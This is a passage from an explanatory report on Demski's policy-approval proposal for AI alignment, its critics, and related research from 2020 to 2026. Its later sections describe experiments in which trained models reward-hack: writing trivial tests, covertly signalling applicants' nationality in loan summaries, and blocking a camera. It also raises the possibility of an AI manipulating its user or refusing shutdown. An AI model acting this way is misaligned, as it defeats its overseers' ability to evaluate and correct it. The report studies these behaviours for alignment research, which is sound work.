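Another reader rejected the whole aim. They wanted a helper that would leave them happiest with the resulting world, rather than one that did what they thought they would prefer, which they could get by giving orders. They admitted that their goal becomes difficult if the helper's actions change their preferences. Demski's replies about planning and trusted algorithms show that his rule allows much more than following orders. But those replies do not help when the AI has a good idea that the person has no reason to trust, and Demski conceded that people can easily be mistaken about which subroutines deserve their trust.

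### Whether a person's prior is worth keeping

Demski acknowledged that real people probably have incoherent beliefs, and not only because they cannot do all the mathematics. The AI would therefore have to decide which parts of P_H are "real" and which are irrational, just as a value learner must for U_H. This brings back the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described. Under policy approval, the AI does not need to separate a rational person's beliefs from their values, but it would still have to separate a real person's beliefs and values from their errors.

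Wei Dai doubted that his own prior contained anything real for an AI to preserve. He was very confused about what his prior should be, and would happily change it if someone gave him correct solutions to various philosophical problems. He thought that whether an AI should use human beliefs or its own depended mostly on what probabilities are. If they measure something objective, such as how much each possible world exists, he would want the AI to use its greater intelligence to find the correct prior. If they measure how much he cares about each world, he might want the AI to learn and use his prior. He was surprised that Demski had left this question out.

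The question also matters for the argument from rotation. If probability is a form of caring, it is natural to treat probability and utility as one object. But if there is an objectively correct prior, an AI that replaces a person's beliefs with better ones may be correcting a mistake, as the value learner is supposed to do.

Demski gave two answers. People who know they are confused about probability also expect that certain philosophical arguments would change their minds. An AI that plans from their prior would take this into account, act differently if such arguments turned up, and perhaps spend a lot of computing power looking for them. This is a good answer for people who can recognize a sound argument, but it is less reassuring if their standards for judging arguments are also wrong.

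In his other answer, Demski conceded that he accepted the proposal only as far as he accepted UDT, which was "not entirely". He did not know how to combine UDT with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them with further computation. It is unclear whether the method's probabilities after a limited time contain anything worth fixing forever, and the same is true of a person's prior. Demski suspected that the solution involved how far a person, judging by their own beliefs, trusts other sets of beliefs, but he had not worked it out.

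In a related comment, a reader questioned the assumption that people have a utility function. One attraction of approval-based agents is that people can express preferences that do not fit together neatly, such as wanting to do something but not wanting to be forced to. Demski thought his proposal might handle such preferences better than value learning. He had assumed coherent preferences to keep the post simple, and said he might write about the general case later.

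### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people or machines optimize for it. One commenter called policy alignment a "non-starter" for this reason. They thought it targeted a person's policy rather than whatever generates that policy. Since the policy is a cruder measure than the person's values, they expected it to fail more badly under optimization. They asked Demski whether there was a way around this, and he did not reply.

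The objection rests partly on a misreading of the rule, which evaluates the AI's actions using the person's probabilities and utilities rather than scoring how closely the AI matches their behavior. But the AI would have only estimates of those probabilities and utilities, and searching hard for the best action tends to pick one whose value is overestimated. Suppose the AI considers 1,000 actions that are all worth nothing to the person, and its estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. The action that looks best will have an estimated value of about 32 on average. A value learner has the same problem with its estimates of utility and of the world. Nobody in the discussion showed which approach would make larger or more harmful errors.

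Demski's planning example offers a little protection, because the AI won't use a subroutine that the person expects to exploit flaws in a problem statement. He said this wasn't fully satisfactory, since the person might not expect the flaw.

### What the AI still has to know

Demski anticipated that his third test case might seem to count against policy approval too. An AI following policy approval needs its own beliefs to estimate P_H and U_H, so its disagreement with humans could cause trouble in those estimates instead. He thought this was a smaller danger, because the AI would have to be wrong about what people believe and want, not just about whether the plan will work.

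The numbers from that case support Demski's reply. Suppose the AI is unsure whether the humans give the plan a 0.99 chance of success, which makes it worth +89 to them, or a 0.10 chance, which makes it worth −890. Averaging over the two possibilities, the AI would act only if it was more than 91% sure of the first. It could also ask the humans, which may be possible even when there is no time to test the plan. The reply works if the AI can estimate human beliefs more reliably than it can predict how its plans will turn out.

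He also asked whether a value learner would adopt policy approval on its own if people wanted it to. He thought it wouldn't, but he wasn't sure. People might want an AI to cooperate with them even when it expects the result to be worse by their values, and a value learner would give that wish some weight. But it would use its own beliefs to judge whether to switch to policy approval. As with the safeguards in the third test case, the wish would have to outweigh the good the AI expected from plans people oppose.

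The size of a real AI's policy was a harder problem. The AI's epistemic state, e, might be an enormous stream of data, with parts that no human could understand, and the person's prior might not even include some important possibilities. Demski suggested that the AI choose among compact, abstract descriptions of its policy. A person can evaluate "Buy a ticket when you are confident of the numbers" but not a complete record of the simulation behind that confidence. Demski noted, however, that a policy written as a short computer program might still be impossible for people to understand, and that it is unclear what would make a simpler description correct. His answer to the lottery objection depends on people being able to judge the AI's policy, so it is incomplete too.

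### Asking when the two rules disagree

One commenter expected it to be easy to find cases where policy approval does something intuitively bad. If forced to choose a design immediately, the commenter would have the AI maximize human utility under the AI's own beliefs, but ask for clarification whenever its choice differed too much from the choice under policy approval. Demski agreed that counterexamples would be easy to find, but thought they would be harder to find than counterexamples to value learning. He argued that if the human is coherent, one can prove that policy approval does what the human would want in a more comprehensive sense.

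He did not discuss the compromise itself. It has practical appeal, because the AI could act on its better knowledge in ordinary cases and consult people about the plans they would oppose. But the AI would have to estimate human beliefs to notice a disagreement, and separate human values from those beliefs to make its own choice, so the compromise has the learning problems of both approaches. Its designers would also have to decide how large a difference should prompt the AI to consult people, and what it should do if nobody can answer in time.

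## How the idea was restated and tested, 2020 to 2026

Most of the 2018 commenters imagined a person and an AI who describe the world in the same terms but disagree about the facts. In that case, the AI's more accurate beliefs can simply replace the person's. From 2020 on, Demski argued mainly from cases where this is harder because the AI's model of the world doesn't include the things the person cares about.

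### Values that refer to a person's own model

In *The Pointers Problem* (November 2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that human values depend on latent variables, which are things a person infers rather than observes directly. People's senses give them light and sound, but they care about trees, friends and whether a smiling stranger is really happy. These are variables in a person's model of the world, and an AI with a different model may have nothing that matches them. Wentworth's extreme example is a person who wants ghosts to actually be happy, not just to believe that they are. An AI cannot make ghosts happy because they do not exist.

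Problems can also arise with things that do exist. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank those worlds. The person ranks worlds low when the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but misses the killings in worlds where no picture shows them. The AI may conclude that the person wants genocides to stay out of the news.

One could instead ask the person to rank the AI's possible actions. This amounts to maximizing expected utility under the person's own model, which is close to Demski's rule. Wentworth argued in its favor that the utility function makes sense only inside that model, because its inputs are the model's variables. But he also gave three reasons why it would fail in practice: people lack the processing power to predict everything an AI's action would do, their models may predict badly, and some actions may not fit into their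 models at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern thinker's. An AI that uses the person's model may therefore be wrong about what will happen, but if it switches to a better model, it may lose track of what the person's values refer to.

A commenter expected an advanced AI to find the matching variables easily, because it would understand what people mean by ordinary English words. Wentworth replied that understanding is not enough. Suppose engineers train an AI to maximize how often its user presses a button, and the user offers to press it in return for a fusion generator design. The AI may know exactly what the user intends and still supply a design with side effects that the user won't notice until after pressing the button. The commenter thought this was a separate problem of motivation. Language models have since become very good at understanding what people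 mean, so Wentworth's reply is now more important than the commenter's original point.

### The prior people would endorse

Demski endorsed Wentworth's account and argued in the comments that it implies an AI serving a perfect Bayesian should use that person's beliefs as well as their utility function. He concluded that learning a person's prior is as much a part of alignment as learning their values. An AI that knows a person's utility function perfectly but believes the moon is made of blue cheese can still make plans the person has no reason to trust. He also repeated his 2018 reply that an AI using a person's prior can still rely on any model the person trusts.

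He also saw why the proposal had put people off. Real human beliefs are, in his words, "radically broken and irrational", and nobody wants a powerful AI to act on them. He therefore revised the proposal so that the AI would use the prior people would endorse on reflection, rather than one extracted from their behavior or brains. People often find out that something they valued is not part of the real world, and they have views on how one ought to respond. Demski wanted the AI to learn those views, which may differ from how people actually respond.

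This partly answers Wei Dai's doubt that his own prior contained anything worth preserving, because people can endorse a way of forming beliefs that they don't yet follow. But it makes the target harder to define. In the 2018 rule, P_H was a probability function that a rational person already had, whereas the endorsed prior is the result of reflection that nobody has carried out. Different ways of reflecting might lead to different priors. To decide which priors count, an AI would need more of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann had shown it cannot get from behavior.

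Demski doubted that a general method for matching variables in one model to variables in another could solve Wentworth's problem, because how to match them depends on the person's own preferences. But Wentworth thought such a method probably exists, as long as it can report an error when a variable has no match, as with ghosts. He accepted that there is no obviously correct way to handle those errors, and that a fully satisfactory solution would still need the kind of philosophical work Demski had in mind.

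In another comment, Demski partly blamed his own presentation for the resistance in 2018. He had written mainly about beliefs, which made it easy to imagine an AI that shared its user's concepts and was only more accurate. He had also focused too much on one mathematical proposal and too little on the general idea. After Wentworth's account, he thought it might seem almost obvious that an AI has to start from human concepts and improve them in ways that humans endorse. Q Home's *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* (April 2025) still emphasized beliefs. It classes policy approval as "Anti-Copernican" because the idea ranks human beliefs, even flawed ones, above the AI's.

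### Models that people have reason to trust

Demski restated the idea more fully in January 2021. He separated several difficulties that readers had run together. One was a mismatch of ontologies, in which two models of the world are built from different sets of things and concepts. His main example was depression. People talk about it as one hidden condition that causes many symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a group of problems that reinforce one another.

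Suppose humans could think of depression only as a single condition, and wanted to eliminate it. An AI understands all the linked problems involved in detail, but its model has no variable for "depression". It should not aim to convince people that depression is gone, and if it uses the crude human model, it will treat their depression badly. Wentworth had suggested translating human values into the AI's terms as faithfully as possible. Demski thought this was close to right, but there may be no good translation, and he did not want an AI to act on a bad one just because it was the best available.

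Demski looked at the problem from the position of the people who want help. They cannot follow the AI's model, but they can watch what the AI does, examine its design and form beliefs about whether it is succeeding. They may come to believe that it estimates a patient's depression more accurately than they do, much as they might defer to an outstanding psychiatrist. Demski proposed that an AI should maximize human values using models that humans believe are good at tracking the things they care about. People must believe that the AI's estimate correlates with the truth. If designers instead aimed for the AI's estimate to agree with people's own, the AI would have a reason to fool those people.

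A calculation with numbers made up for this report shows how a person's own beliefs can lead her to defer to an AI. A woman thinks her brother is still depressed, while an AI estimates that he has recovered. She considered the two possibilities equally likely before either judgment was made. She believes that her judgments are right 70% of the time and the AI's 90% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Her own beliefs then imply that the probability of recovery is 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), or about 79%. If she thought the AI was right only 60% of the time, the probability would be about 39%, and she would go with her own judgment.

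The 2018 rule gives the same answers here, because P_H already contains her opinion of the AI. The restatement differs when the person cannot represent what the AI knows. The 2018 rule requires the person's probabilities to cover every consequence of the AI's action, whereas the restatement uses the AI's model to predict the consequences and human beliefs to determine whether that model is good enough to use.

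This gives a better answer to the objection that policy approval limits an AI to what humans know. It also eases the problem that a person could never evaluate an AI's full policy, since people only have to judge whether its models are reliable. But people may still misjudge which models to trust. Demski also gave no formula for how well a model tracks something that may not exist in the form people imagine. He kept the original idea as an alternative, noting that people can sometimes be confident that an AI's policy will have good results even if they aren't convinced that it tracks every variable they care about.

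He developed the ghost example to show why reflection matters. In it, people's reasons for honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives all rest on pleasing their ancestors' ghosts. If they learned that there were no ghosts, they would eventually come to believe something else, and an AI might predict exactly what. But they would not trust that reaction now, and would want help thinking it through. The 2018 rule would use whatever their prior implied about a world without ghosts. One commenter found the case contrived, since few of a real person's values depend on any single concept, and someone who learned that ghosts do not exist would still protect their family. The example is therefore a poor guide to how often the problem would occur, but it does show that a person's predicted reaction can differ from the one they would endorse.

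Demski also considered whether an AI should serve the beliefs and values a person has at each moment or those they had when they switched it on. In the first case, the AI has no reason to manipulate the person's future values, but its goals change whenever theirs do. In the second, its goals are stable, but it might manipulate the person's later self or refuse to let them shut it down. Demski added that an AI working correctly would do either only if the earlier self would have approved. This is a drawback of the fixed prior in the 2018 rule, which he had hoped would make an AI more willing to accept correction.

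### How an AI with the same prior could do better

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the mathematical theory of learning agents, took up Demski's point in a review of Wentworth's post. She agreed that the AI should use the user's prior as well as their utility function, because running the AI should be rational from the user's point of view. But she did not see how such an AI could do any better than the user. Inferring a user's prior and utility function from behavior requires assuming that the user already acts almost optimally by that prior, and the AI would then use the same prior and utility function.

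Kosoy answered that the AI has different channels for acting and observing than the user does. A person guessing how a hidden coin landed will be right half the time, while an AI that has the same prior but can see the coin will always be right. People also expect an AI to be more intelligent, not just better equipped. Kosoy replied that greater intelligence can be treated as a kind of equipment. She called her framework for this Turing reinforcement learning. In it, one of the AI's extra channels is a programmable computer, which in effect lets the AI consider a richer set of hypotheses than the user can.

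Treating a program's output as something an agent observes helps with a gap in the 2018 exchange. Demski's perfectly rational person could learn nothing from a calculator, so an AI could get no credit under the rule for pure calculation. If the output is an observation, the user can be uncertain about it beforehand and expect to benefit from an AI that runs the program.

Kosoy also suggested how a utility function could still apply after the user's picture of the world changes. The user starts with a loose model whose states have values attached, and every more detailed hypothesis comes with a map from its states back to the loose ones. Depression might have a single cause under one hypothesis and be a network of symptoms under another, but each hypothesis's map would show which of its states count as "depressed", and the utility would follow from that. The loose model never changes, so the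 user's concepts have to be flexible enough from the start to fit whatever the world turns out to be like. She left open what an AI could reliably learn when two hypotheses predict the same observations but differ in value.

### Rewarding forecasts instead of results

Two lines of research published in 2025 deal with the difference between what people believe about an AI's actions and what those actions actually do, but neither tests Demski's rule.

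*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested a training method developed at Google DeepMind called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The paper's senior author, Rohin Shah, had summarized and disagreed with Demski's post in 2018. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI learns to take actions that lead to high total reward over a whole task, so it may learn "reward hacks", strategies that score well but that its designers would not want. Under MONA, each action earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. Later results never change the reward for earlier actions, so the AI gains nothing in training by setting up a trick that the overseer doesn't understand.

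In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model writing the tests learned to make them correct but very simple, which made the code trivial to write. This version earned more measured reward than the MONA version but did worse on a separate set of good tests.

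In another test, the AI summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary AI learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and questioned the same finances when the applicant was English. The MONA version's decisions were about as good as they could be without using nationality.

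The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The AI should push one box into the hole, but it can get more reward by blocking a camera with one box and then pushing both in. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, extracted the rates for neural-network agents from the published data and then replaced the ideal overseer with one that had to learn from examples.

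| Training | Blocks the camera | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row comes from a short pilot. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and it mostly failed at the task. Its lack of cheating is therefore weak evidence that a learned overseer would be safe with a more capable agent.

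Like policy approval, MONA credits actions for what someone expects of them. Farquhar and colleagues cite Christiano's approval-directed agents as a similar target. But MONA's overseer judges each step as it happens, with no fixed prior, and the overseers in these experiments were models and formulas whose forecasts did not represent any particular person's beliefs. The experiments also compared MONA with ordinary training, whereas Demski compared policy approval with value learning.

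Two of the findings are still relevant to Demski's argument. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on what happened after a fixed copy of the model finished the job, the AI went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. The protection depended on judging an action by how good it seemed in advance. They also warned against overseers relying on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, for their forecasts. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, leading the overseer to unknowingly approve a trick. In his 2018 replies, Demski lets an AI use any algorithm the person trusts, which has the same weakness.

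The method also has the drawback that Demski's critics expected. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that experts at first took for a blunder. An AI would have great difficulty learning such a move under MONA, because no overseer would have approved of it beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

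### Separating evaluators' beliefs from their values

The opposite approach is to find out what people believe so that the influence of those beliefs can be removed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) begins with a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Human evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner given the evaluators' beliefs could credit their approval to grasping, which they thought they saw.

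In their theory, a person values a few features and rates each item by adding up the values of the features they believe it has. For example, a child called Alice rates four stories. The numbers under each feature in the table show how strongly she believes each story has that feature.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear telling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
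| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The four equations have four unknowns and a single solution, in which Alice values rule-breaking at −2, non-linear storytelling at 2, scariness at 1 and moral lessons at −1. An AI can then use these values to predict how much she would like a story she has never read.

Mistaken beliefs can make such an inference impossible. In another example, an evaluator rates four pieces of code and fails to notice that one has a security flaw. Because the evaluator thinks all four are free of flaws, the ratings contain no information about how bad flaws are, and they fit even a function that rewards flaws. Adding a fifth piece of code with a flaw that the evaluator does notice solves the problem. Suppose valid code is worth 3 to the evaluator and a flaw −5 (numbers made up for this reference). Valid code with a flaw then gets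 a 3 if the evaluator misses the flaw and a −2 if the evaluator notices it. A learner that is given the evaluator's beliefs recovers the −5, while one designed as if the evaluator saw both flaws has to average the two ratings and would put the value of a flaw at −2.5.

This is value learning with a correction for mistakes, so the AI pursues human values using its own, better information. It succeeds in the examples because Lang and Forré assume that the AI already knows what the evaluator believes. They show that some assumption like this is necessary, since any ratings and any values are compatible with a trivial model in which the only feature is "goodness". The beliefs they model also concern only what the AI has done, while the disagreements in Demski's test cases are about what will happen next or which worlds are likely at all.

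Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly. They prove that a broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model can, and if the ratings still single out one answer. They suggest building the broader model from the internal representations of a large AI model, which would work if a linear translation exists from those representations to human concepts and also fits the evaluator's beliefs. This linear translation is a more exact version of the one that Wentworth favored and Demski doubted. They did not test their proposal experimentally.

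Feedback alone may not be enough to train an AI to report truths that its evaluator cannot check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable agent will learn to report what the evaluator believes. Demski's 2021 restatement warned against this outcome, in which an AI matches people's estimates and not the truth. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026), the AI instead corrects its human teacher. During a card-sorting task, it looks for signs that the teacher is wrong about what it has learned, and tells the teacher what it knows when the mistake seems large enough to matter.

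### Demski's later work on trust

In 2018 Demski suspected that the answer to Wei Dai depended on how far a person, judging by their own beliefs, trusts other sets of beliefs. Trust has since become his main subject. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studied when an agent keeps its properties over time, which it must do to trust its later selves or the successors it builds. Earlier researchers had required an agent to prove that its successor's actions would meet some standard, but Löb's theorem, a result in logic, severely limits what a system can prove about its own reliability. Demski and colleagues sketched results for agents that maximize expected utility, using several versions of UDT.

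He has since given such questions a lower priority. According to *Abram Demski*, his mentor page at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, he now studies agents that update on evidence in the ordinary way, which he considers somewhat closer to what happens at leading AI companies. Of the three test cases from 2018, the closest to his present work is the disagreement with no time to settle it, the only one that did not depend on UDT.

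He models human scientific and philosophical progress as one reasoner that uses logical induction and the progress of AI as another, and he asks when the first should trust the second. *What Comes with Cheap Math* describes a collaboration with Anson Berns on trust between such reasoners, in which Anthropic's model Claude checks the proofs in the formal language Lean. A general answer would help fill a gap in the 2021 restatement, which relied on people's beliefs about whether an AI's models track the truth but did not specify when those beliefs would be justified.
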